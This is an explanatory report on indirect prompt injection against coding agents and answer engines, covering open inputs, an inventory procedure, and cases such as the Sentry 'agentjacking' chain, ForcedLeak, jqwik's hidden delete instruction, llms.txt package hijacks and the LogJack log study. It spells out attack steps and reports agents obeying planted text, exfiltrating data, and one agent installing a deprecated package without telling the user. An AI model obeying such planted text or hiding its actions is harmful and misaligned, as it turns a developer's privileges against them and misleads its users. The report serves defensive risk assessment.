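# AI Systems That Act on Data Anyone Can Write: Assessing and Limiting the Risk

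## What open inputs are and why AI systems act on them

An open input is a data source that an AI system reads and that people outside the operator's control can write to. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and chooses its data sources and permissions. A Reddit thread is an open input for an assistant that searches the web, since anyone with an account can comment on it. An inbox is another, because strangers can send mail. A company's crash log can also be an open input, though the company may think of it as internal, because the reports often come from software on customers' machines, and whoever controls a machine can influence what its reports contain.

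Software has taken in untrusted data for decades, and engineers generally know how to handle it. Large language models disrupt the usual methods. These models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and companies now connect them to company files, databases and the web and let them take actions.

A coding agent is a language model that reads code and connected services, edits files and runs commands for a developer. An answer engine searches the web and writes one answer from the results. A deep-research agent is an answer engine that breaks a question into many searches and writes a long report with citations. The products look different, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, put chatbot search and agents that operate a browser in one class because both combine a developer's instructions with untrusted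 content from the web.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are outside programs or services (such as a search engine, a command line or a payment system) that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data services. A firm that tracks software errors can set up one MCP server, a program that offers its data in the standard form, and every agent that supports MCP can then query it. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a developer can connect an agent to text from thousands of unknown people in a few minutes without quite realizing it.

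An attacker can exploit open inputs without supplying a malicious tool or service. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent, its tools and the services behind them all work as they should, and that the attacker only posts a comment or sends an email. A malicious MCP server is a separate danger, because an agent cannot tell it from a legitimate one, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026).

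### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to look at this week's crashes and fix the most common one. Most agents then run some version of the loop that Choi and colleagues describe.

1. At the start, the agent's context (the text that the model reads each time it runs) holds only the system prompt, in which the agent's developer describes the tools and sets rules of behaviour.
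2. The surrounding software adds the user's request to the context and sends all of it to the model.
3. The model outputs a tool call, in this case a query for recent error reports.
4. The software runs the tool. The error-tracking service returns its records, and the software appends them to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs the next step, perhaps opening a file or running a command. The software carries it out, appends the result, and the loop continues until the model outputs a final answer.

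An answer engine follows the same loop, but it sends search queries instead of error queries and reads web pages instead of crash records. Tools often return much more text than the model needs, and *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) bases its defence on this observation.

By the fifth step, a stranger's words and the developer's request sit in one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text (a word or part of one) that a model processes. The same layers of the network handle all of them, with no hard barrier between instructions and data, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* An ordinary model also converts instructions and data into numbers by the same rule. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing this by rotating the numerical representation of data so that the network can more easily tell it apart from instructions.

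Developers' software inserts special markers where the user's turn begins and where a tool's output begins, so outsiders do not normally control the markers. But no component of the model checks them before text takes effect. Training only makes the model tend to treat text after a tool marker as information, and this can fail.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how easily models mistake one source of text for another. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then wrapped real users' messages from 200 conversations in the marker for tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the marker.

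This matters for behaviour too. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command scored as least like user text and 70% when it scored as most like it. The probing experiment used four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the result may be weaker in the largest commercial systems. It would be surprising if it disappeared there, since those systems also process all their input as a single sequence.

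*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that was both reliable and useful. Developers have since trained models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk, but that some confusion remains possible as long as trusted and untrusted text share a context.

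### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is text placed in material a model will read, so that the model does what the text's writer wants. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Until then, people who studied prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, typing directly to the model. Greshake and colleagues saw that once a model retrieves documents, a third party can influence someone else's session by writing something the model is likely to retrieve.

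They built mock applications on OpenAI models, with tools for search, email and stored notes, and fed them prepared content. They also tested two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they put text in the hidden comments of a local web page and opened it in a browser whose sidebar let the chatbot read the current page. In one session, a tester playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about his work, got him to say he was a journalist, and later offered him a link designed to send his name to the attacker. The planted text specified the goal, but the model chose how to persuade him. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them were also not blocked when they came from a page.

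Copilot was a harder target, and the injections were much less effective inside larger programs. The paper consists of demonstrations on models from early 2023 and gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how often it works.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages. Site owners had written about four fifths of them, and only 220 came from visitors' comments and similar contributions. The team then tested such text on 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These results are fairly reassuring about crude attacks but much less informative about subtle ones, because a search for known phrases cannot find injections that avoid them.

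### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers usually compare this problem to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A poorly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's form entry into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types the right characters can end the data portion early and add a command that the database then runs. Programs prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately so that the database never interprets the entry as a command.

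Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in one respect: in both, a system treats data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model takes the line as an instruction.

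The comparison with SQL injection breaks down when it comes to a fix. Engineers can keep a database's commands separate from its values because the database engine already treats them differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Marking the data, training the model to prefer certain instructions and scanning for attacks are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers on their behalf. Engineers can fix the classical kind of confused deputy, but he doubts that they can fix a language model in the same way.

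Wrongly comparing prompt injection to SQL injection leads engineers to look for a patch, install a product and consider the problem solved. David C wants operators to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every measure, and to ask whether a language model suits the job if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in being more optimistic, wrote in the same month that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

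An architecture like ASIDE may help a good deal, and might yet supply something like the parameterised query. Its stated aim, though, is to make it easier for a model to avoid following instructions in data, not to guarantee that it will. Even a guarantee would cover only text that gives instructions.

### Planted instructions and planted claims

A planted instruction is injected text that tells the model to do something, like the hidden line in the CV. A planted claim is injected text that states something false, such as a wrong fix or a fake product, and lets the model draw the conclusion. For example, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), one sentence added to a Reddit search snippet praises a nonexistent restaurant near Austin.

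A model that never follows instructions found in retrieved text can still be misled by false information in it. If a user asks where to eat in Austin, the model has to use what the pages say about restaurants, and a false sentence there contains no command for it to refuse. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting agents while they run, gives a similar example with a payment. A user asks an agent to pay Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent must read the number from a tool. If somebody has changed it, the payment goes to the wrong account even though the agent followed only the user's instructions. An agent that ignored all outside data would avoid this problem but could not do either task.

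Defences that look for instructions fail in such cases because there are none to find. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about language models that help investigators examine seized devices, where the suspect wrote much of the material. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly argues that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Recognising such an attack becomes as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to judge it.

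The experiments mostly agree:

- Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, compared three web pages with the same styling and delivery on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Text phrased as a command set off the model's checks, and text phrased as a statement passed. Three cases are a hint and no more.
- Choi and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials against strong agent defences, while false data disguised as trusted records succeeded in up to 50%.
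- In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one plausible false article at the top of the search results caused the accuracy of six frontier models to collapse. Truthful pages were available throughout, and the models hardly searched further.
- *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that deep-research agents adopted false conclusions after limited exposure to misleading sources, and that defences before and after the research stage made this rarer without ending it.

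Planted claims do not always work. In work by Thornton, cited by Breitinger and colleagues, comments asserting that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. A likely reason is that a code reviewer can check the assertion against the code, while an assistant recommending restaurants has no such check. If so, planted claims are weakest where the system can verify them and does, unlike the models in *The Synthetic Web*, which could have checked but mostly did not.

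AI systems also sometimes treat a claim as an instruction. For example, a log entry may claim that a certain command repairs a fault, and some models run the command. *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that debug from cloud logs, found that models differ in whether they treat such text as information or as an order. An agent that runs every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

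### Blast radius and the two cases

The blast radius of an input is all the harm a hostile author could do through it. It depends on how many people or systems the harm reaches and how badly it affects each one.

Much of the harm an attacker can do depends on the AI system's permissions. Breitinger and colleagues observe that an attacker can only corrupt the conclusions of a read-only model, whereas a model that can write files, run programs or reach the network can also act on its surroundings. David C's rule of thumb for models with these abilities is to imagine handing the attacker the tools directly. A read-only model can still contribute to harm if people act on its corrupted conclusions.

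A coding agent may read an error feed, the stream of crash reports that an error-tracking service collects from running software. Researchers have already used a fake report to make such agents run the researchers' code with the developer's own privileges, as The Next Web describes in *Agentjacking*. An answer engine may draw on user-generated content, meaning pages that the public can add to or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. It may be unable to change any files, but a great many people can ask it the same question.

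## List every input and who can write to it

An operator must know whose text the system reads before working out what a hostile author could do. Most companies already keep lists of their software, suppliers and user accounts, but these lists don't show who wrote the text the model reads.

### The procedure

1. List every source from which text can enter the model's context. Connected services and search results are the obvious ones. Files in the code repository, the output of programs that the agent runs, and the descriptions that come with each tool also count.
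2. For each source, ask who can put text there. Count everyone who is able to, whether or not they seem to have a reason.
3. Follow the text back to its author. If a source collects text from somewhere else, ask the same question about that place, and continue until the trail reaches the people who choose the words.
4. Record the least trusted writer whose text gets in without anyone at the company checking it first. Date the entry, and repeat the exercise when someone connects a new tool.

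Listing every input is harder than it looks because coding agents add sources themselves. Glow Labs, a security research group, reviewed transcripts of sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026), the agent appears to have taken the server's name from its training data in 98% of those sessions. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and never told the user. Glow Labs chose only sessions with an abandoned server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents install or suggest one. The finding does suggest that asking developers which servers they use will produce an incomplete list.

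These servers don't appear in company records. They run through npx, a command that downloads a package from npm (the main public registry of JavaScript packages) and runs it without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. Software inventories don't list them either, so they can only be found on the developer's own machine.

The third step matters because an authenticated connection does not imply a trusted author. In the ForcedLeak case, described in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), planted instructions arrived through a public web form. Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, saved the submission as an ordinary sales lead. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent to process the lead, the agent followed the instructions, looked up sensitive records and sent them out through the address of an image.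 The employee's account and the agent's database connection were both valid, but anyone could have filled in the form.

### Four classes of writer

Writers can be sorted into four classes: insiders, suppliers, registered users and anyone. Insiders are employees and contractors, whom the company can identify and hold responsible. Suppliers are the people and firms whose software or services the company has chosen to use, such as the maintainer of a code library or the publisher of an MCP server. Registered users need an account on some service, which is usually free and often requires only an email address. The last class, anyone, needs no account.

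Web pages belong to the "anyone" class because anybody can put up a site, although posting on an existing site often requires an account. Error feeds belong there too, because the key that lets a program submit crash reports is usually public. Visitors can also write to server logs, even though the logs look internal, because a web server typically records the requested address and the browser's name, and the visitor can set both to any text. The same is true of much other telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and traces that software emits about its own running.

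Registered users can write to a public issue tracker, where people report bugs and request features. Package documentation comes from suppliers, at least when a developer chose the package deliberately, but often no one did. Nesbitt (2026), in *package security problems for ai agents*, describes attackers who register a name one character away from a popular package's, so that an agent looking for a tool installs theirs instead. Models also invent package names when they write code, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Suppliers can also write to a program's output, because every library the program uses can print to it. So can anyone whose data the program displays.

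Few inputs come from insiders alone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run networks and cloud services. These agents read material including tickets, runbooks (written procedures for handling faults), configuration files and monitoring data. Employees write the runbooks, but a ticket may contain the full text of a customer's email.

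Review by insiders also fails sometimes. The Help Net Security article on ForcedLeak describes how a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) hijacked the coding assistant Amazon Q and told it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. A project that accepts changes from the public has outside writers, and only the company's review keeps them from having the same write access as insiders.

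### Three cases of indirect writing

In each of the following cases from 2026, the developer connected the agent only to things that looked ordinary, but someone else's text or code came in through them.

jqwik is a library for testing programs written in Java. In version 1.10.0 its developer, Johannes Link, who objects to generative AI, made the library print a line telling AI agents to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. Jacobs, in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, explains how it stayed out of sight. Link surrounded the line with ANSI escape sequences, codes that control how a terminal displays text, so that a person watching the screen would see nothing. An agent that reads the raw output receives the line in full.

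Another Java developer, Ramon Batllet, noticed it and complained on GitHub. Link then documented the behaviour in the release notes. Batllet reported that Anthropic's Claude had recognised the instruction and ignored it, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) expresses doubt that the line affected any coding agent. No damage is known, but the case is useful for the inventory because few people would think to list test results as an untrusted input. The agent ran the tests at the developer's request and on the developer's own machine, yet the output contained a supplier's message that the developer could not see.

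Hackaday also mentions projects that put hostile instructions in AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents. A developer who downloads such a project lets its maintainers write to a part of the agent's context that the agent is built to take guidance from.

The next case starts without a hostile author. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. On a software company's site, it often includes installation commands. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan by researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, of 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. The researchers found 8,265 of these files, counting a longer variant, and 120 of them named a software package or web domain that nobody had registered.

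The names were available because companies had renamed a package, moved it, mistyped it or let a domain expire, and few people open an llms.txt file to correct it. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. One from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen followed. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

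Pandex also tested agents directly by asking them, in one sentence, to build a small project using all of a vendor's documentation. GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the researchers' package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort did so 30% of the time. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because a request to use all the documentation makes the agent more likely to find the file. But the contacts from real companies are hard to dismiss, and an attacker had exploited one company's file before the researchers found the error. The website of Clerk, which sells login systems, gave a command that normally runs a small program from one of Clerk's own packages. If that package was not installed, the command instead downloaded malware that a stranger had uploaded to npm under the program's name. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026)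 reports that Clerk corrected the file after the researchers' warning.

Clerk wrote the file itself, so checking who wrote it would not have caught the problem there. The operator also has to check who controls whatever the text refers to. Any name that nobody owns in effect belongs to the "anyone" class.

A company that publishes an llms.txt file often did not write it and may not have read it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web, collected 584,107 of these files in July 2026. It reported in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) that about 68% came from templates and that the website builder Wix accounted for 41% of all the files. Some files still contained an unfilled placeholder for the company's name.

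The third case is a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, and it defeats inspection in a different way. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* sets out the chain:

1. A code repository contains normal-looking setup instructions and a Python package.
2. The package fails on first use, by design, and its error message recommends an initialisation command.
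3. The agent runs the command, as it would to recover from any routine error.
4. The command runs a script, which looks up a DNS TXT record (a text field that the owner of a domain can edit at any time) and executes whatever the record contains.

In the demonstration, the record opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The agent never read the harmful part, and a human reviewer or scanner examining the repository would have missed it too, because it was not stored there. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute at run time, and that developers treat setup scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the AI tool advises.

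A source checked for the inventory on Monday may have different contents on Tuesday, even if it is not a malicious repository. Many companies configure their MCP servers to load the latest version of a package each time the agent starts, so the publisher can change what the agent runs without any action by the company.

### How common planted text is

Several groups have searched for planted text, and it is rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight pages per million, spread across 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. They searched half of a monthly web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, by hand where simple rules could not classify them. Fewer than half of the matches were actual injections. The rest were tutorials, news articles and similar pages that discuss prompt injection without attempting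 it.

Visitors' comments and similar contributions made up a tiny share of the injections but appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts. Site owners account for large numbers of injections because one setting can repeat the same line on thousands of pages. Many owners put the line in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. A tool that passes only the page's text to the model would drop it.

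Most of these attempts were not very sinister. Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. The largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output garbage. There were 4,093 attempts to stop the system from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to detect bots, 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a person, and just 13 to extract data. Promotion should most interest anyone running an answer engine.

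Google reached a similar view in April 2026. Its security team searched archived web pages for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. The team found pranks, attempts to steer summaries, promotion, attempts to deter AI crawlers, and a few crude efforts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so this could be a modest rise from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, where anyone with an account can post.

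llms.txt files are cleaner still. Common Crawl's search for instructions aimed at models flagged ten files as serious, and only four of the ten contained genuine injections. One was a security researcher's clearly labelled trap and the others were jokes or stunts. Pandex's 120 files with unowned names would not have shown up in such a search, since their text is perfectly innocent.

The figures are higher for the tools that agents install. Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, its Python counterpart PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description). Among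 flagged skills the share was 26%, and 44% told the agent to send data out. Because these percentages cover only flagged items, and the article does not say how many items Ox flagged, they don't show how likely a given server or skill is to be hostile.

Ox's ownership findings are more useful for an inventory. Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where customers can't check the code. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all servers or only the flagged ones. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a separate Ox survey of 15,465 public MCP servers found no vetting by the marketplaces that list them, and found some servers on expired domains. An expired domain has the same weakness as the unowned names in llms.txt, because a stranger can buy it.

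A source should keep its class in the inventory even though planted text is rare on average. Phrase searches undercount subtler planted text, and averages over a billion pages matter little to a targeted company, because the attacker needs to plant only one item in one source that the company's agent reads.

### The inventory for an example company

Suppose a company with 20 developers sells a web application and publishes some of its code. Its coding agent reads an error tracker, a public issue tracker, package documentation and the web. The rest of the staff use an assistant that answers questions from web searches. Working through the procedure produces a list with nine rows. A first attempt would probably have five, one for each of the coding agent's sources and one for the assistant.

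| Read by | Input | How it connects | Who can write the text | Least trusted unchecked writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Error tracker | Company login, through an MCP server | Anyone able to send the tracker a crash report | Anyone |
| Coding agent | Public issue tracker | Company login | Anyone with a free account on the hosting site | Registered users |
| Coding agent | Package documentation | Open web | Package maintainers, their website tools, and whoever claims an unowned name in the text | Anyone |
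| Coding agent | Web pages | Open web | Anyone with a website | Anyone |
| Coding agent | Output of tests and builds | Developer's machine | Maintainers of every library involved | Suppliers |
| Coding agent | Tool descriptions from MCP servers | Set up on each machine | Each server's publisher | Suppliers |
| Coding agent | The company's own code | Company login | Developers, and outsiders whose changes they approve | Insiders |
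| Staff assistant | Ordinary websites | Web search | Anyone with a website | Anyone |
| Staff assistant | Forums and wikis | Web search | Account holders, and anyone where the site allows anonymous edits | Anyone |

The third column does not reliably predict the fifth. The error tracker is behind a company login but accepts text from strangers, and test output stays on the developer's machine but includes text written by people the company has never dealt with. Security reviewers who focused on logins would approve the error tracker and worry about the open web, although strangers can write to both.

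Some entries depend on facts the company has to check. If its tests replay real customer data, customers can write to the test output, and that row moves from suppliers to anyone. If the agent can read proposed code changes before a developer has approved them, the last of the coding agent's rows moves from insiders to registered users, because anyone with an account on the hosting site can propose a change. If the developers forbid the agent to install unapproved packages, an unowned package name in the documentation can do much less harm, though the text around it can still mislead the agent.

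The row for MCP servers covers up to 20 separate lists, since each developer can add servers and an agent may choose one on a developer's behalf, so someone has to collect the settings from all 20 machines. For each server found, Ox suggests asking who controls it, whether the company can verify the code it runs, and whether the company would know if that code changed. When a server runs on the publisher's own machines, the company usually can't verify the code or tell when it changes, so it should record when it last checked that server and check it more often than the others.

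## Follow a false error report into a coding agent

The example company's error tracker is behind a login, but anyone can write to it. In June 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue AI agents, demonstrated an attack that needs only this write access, which it calls "agentjacking". The attack starts with a key that anyone can copy from a website and ends with the attacker's program running on a developer's computer.

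### Six permitted steps

Tenet chose Sentry, a popular error-tracking service. A company that uses Sentry builds a key, the Data Source Name (DSN), into its software, which uses it to send a report whenever something fails. On a website, part of that software runs in the visitor's browser, so every visitor downloads the key. Sentry documents this as safe, because the key can submit reports but can't read any.

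Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) and The Hacker News describe the attack step by step. At each step, whoever acts has permission to do so.

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website. Sentry intends the key to be public, so this is not theft.
2. The attacker uses the key to send Sentry a false crash report. Sentry accepts it because error tracking depends on taking reports from browsers that nobody at the company controls.
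3. The false report contains markdown, a simple notation for headings and code blocks. Once Sentry's MCP server returns the report, the markdown produces a "Resolution" section that looks just like Sentry's own guidance and recommends a diagnostic command. Senders are free to fill in the message field as they like.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, which is an ordinary request.
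5. The agent queries the MCP server and receives the false report. The developer's account has the right to read these reports, and the agent is using that account.
6. The agent runs the recommended command, which uses npx to download a package from npm and start it. The developer has allowed the agent to run commands, and npx commands are common in this kind of work.

The package now runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and access keys), Git credentials and the addresses of private repositories.

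Tenet goes too far in concluding that existing security products can't catch the attack because every action is authorised. A firm that requires a person to approve each command, or that blocks connections to unfamiliar servers, has a decent chance of stopping the last step or limiting the damage. But Tenet is right that access rules won't catch the attack, because they check who is acting, and everyone involved has a valid reason for access. David C's confused deputy fits the case well, because the agent uses the developer's powers on a stranger's behalf.

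The danger also depends on combining tools. Sentry's MCP server can only supply data, and the command line by itself doesn't bring in text from strangers. A security team reviewing each connection separately could reasonably approve both.

The fake advice is as much a planted claim as a planted instruction. The developer wanted a fix and the report offers one, so an agent that follows the advice appears to be doing its job. The advice doesn't tell the agent to abandon the developer's request.

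### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet reported 2,388 exposed organisations, tests on more than 100, and a success rate of 85%. It had an interest in reporting striking numbers, since its post appeared on 9 June, eight days before SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's public launch.

Tenet's 2,388 organisations each have a valid public DSN that accepts reports from strangers. Sentry is meant to work this way, so the figure mostly measures how many Sentry customers Tenet looked up. An attack also needs an agent that reads the feed and is allowed to run commands, and the count doesn't show how many of these organisations have one. In this report, exposure means that a planted item is returned to the model during a task, a much stricter condition than Tenet's.

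Sources differ on what the other two numbers mean. The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time. According to Tenet's own summary, more than 100 agents acted on the false errors, while Hackread (2026) says assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's package. The 100 could therefore be the number of tests, which would mean about 85 successes, or the number of successes, which would mean about 118 tests. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent. The Hacker News applies the 85% to several popular assistants, while Forkast (2026), a news site whose articles appear to be machine-written, applies it to Claude Code alone.

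The 85% rate probably comes from Tenet's own machines, where it could see when an agent refused, and the hundred or more executions from real companies. Tenet could tell that an agent at another company had followed the false report because its package ran there. If the agent ignored the report, Tenet would normally not have known, so it could not have counted the failures needed to calculate a rate.

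On that reading, the count is better evidence than the percentage. Even without a denominator, a hundred real executions show that the attack works outside a laboratory, and Hackread reports that at least one took place at a Fortune 100 technology company. Tenet tested tools including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. The 85% shows only that the attack usually worked under conditions Tenet chose.

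### A false report that an agent rejected

On 3 June 2026, six days before Tenet's post, an engineer at Nutrient, which makes document software, noticed an unfamiliar Sentry alert. Nutrient's *Emerging threats* describes the incident in unusual detail. The alert described a configuration problem that needed no code changes, and it recommended running a diagnostic tool. It included what looked like the output of an earlier run, with a note that the results were three days old and needed refreshing.

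Tags are short labels that normally record things like the browser version, but the false report's tags imitated permission settings. One named npx as an allowed command, and another marked file access as blocked. Neither had any effect in Sentry, and a human engineer would have had little use for them, so they make sense only as text for a model.

The engineer searched the web for the error, found nothing, and asked a coding agent to look into it. The agent identified the package as a suspicious imitation of a real one and advised against running it. The name differed by one letter from the one Sentry uses to publish its packages. Nutrient's security team took the package apart without running it. The package would have sent every environment variable to an outside server while printing that it had found no problems. It would also have checked which AI coding tools were on the machine.

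It isn't clear who sent the report. The package labelled its traffic as a Tenet security scan made under responsible disclosure, and Nutrient regards the label as a disguise. But Tenet reported the weakness to Sentry the same day, Hackread dates the end of Tenet's testing to 17 June, and the command in Tenet's demonstration ended with the same option as the one Nutrient received. Few outsiders would have known to imitate Tenet before it published anything. The report may have been one of Tenet's tests, so it is weak evidence that criminals use the method. CPO Magazine also found it unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

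One refusal is compatible with an 85% success rate. The agent objected to the package's name, and a more convincing name would have removed that clue, which suggests that the details matter.

### LogJack: counting the attempts

*LogJack*, by independent researcher Harsh Shah, provides the kind of count that Tenet's figures lack. Shah stored 42 prepared records among realistic log entries in real Amazon cloud services and had eight models investigate them. Any user can get text into logs like these by causing an error, since applications usually record the input that caused it.

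Of the 42 records, 32 contained a planted command. Six of these would have run an attacker's program on the machine. The others would have widened an account's permissions, copied data out, changed settings or created new resources. Some records were crude, with a loud announcement that the system's rules no longer applied. Others cited an invented company procedure by number, or split the command across several lines.

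The models could read the records and issue commands, but Shah's software intercepted each command instead of running it. Shah tested each model on each of the 32 records five times under each set of instructions, for a total of 160 trials per model per set. Shah's main measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the planted item has the effect its author wanted. An attack counted as successful if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

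The remaining ten records were controls that described realistic errors and contained no attack. Some were reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the commands they had used. The controls show how often a model issues dangerous commands when nobody is trying to trick it.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told only to report | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless log |
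|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

In every column except the fourth, the instructions told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. The last column is based on 50 trials per model.

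Llama issued dangerous commands 44% of the time after harmless logs, so much of its problem is unrelated to attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless logs as after hostile ones, so its 15.6% rate is weak evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. However, it did copy the planted command in 8.8% of trials.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the reverse pattern. It never ran a planted command and never issued a dangerous command after a harmless log, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 of the 160 hostile trials. The planted text seems to have led it to choose riskier repairs, even though it didn't run the planted commands. An operator who looked only at the rates for planted commands would miss these cases. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching unvalidated patterns, so some may be false alarms.

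Models also sometimes spotted an attack without fully resisting it. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and Opus in 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one record as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. GPT-4o resisted one of the crude records in all five trials but obeyed a record with an invented procedure number in all five. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying that the logs documented the solution.

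Neither Claude model ran any of the six commands that would have started an attacker's program, yet Tenet's attack succeeded against Claude Code. The two tests may have used different model versions and surrounding software. Tenet's text was also formatted like Sentry's own advice, and its command looked like a routine diagnostic. Shah wrote a fixed set of records by hand, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording the text until something works. A result of 0 in 160 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3% on those records, and it gives no bound for more effective ones. Shah also tested four guardrails, separate filters that scan a model's inputs or outputs for attacks, and they missed nearly all of the planted text.

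### Forbidding action and warning about data

The fourth column of the table shows what Shah calls the passive condition, in which the same instructions also asked the model to investigate and report its findings without making any repairs. Seven of the eight models then ran the planted command in under 2% of trials, and no model still ran dangerous commands when the logs were harmless.

Instructions worked much less well for Tenet. The Next Web reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it, and Forkast quotes Tenet as concluding that "you cannot fix this with a better prompt."

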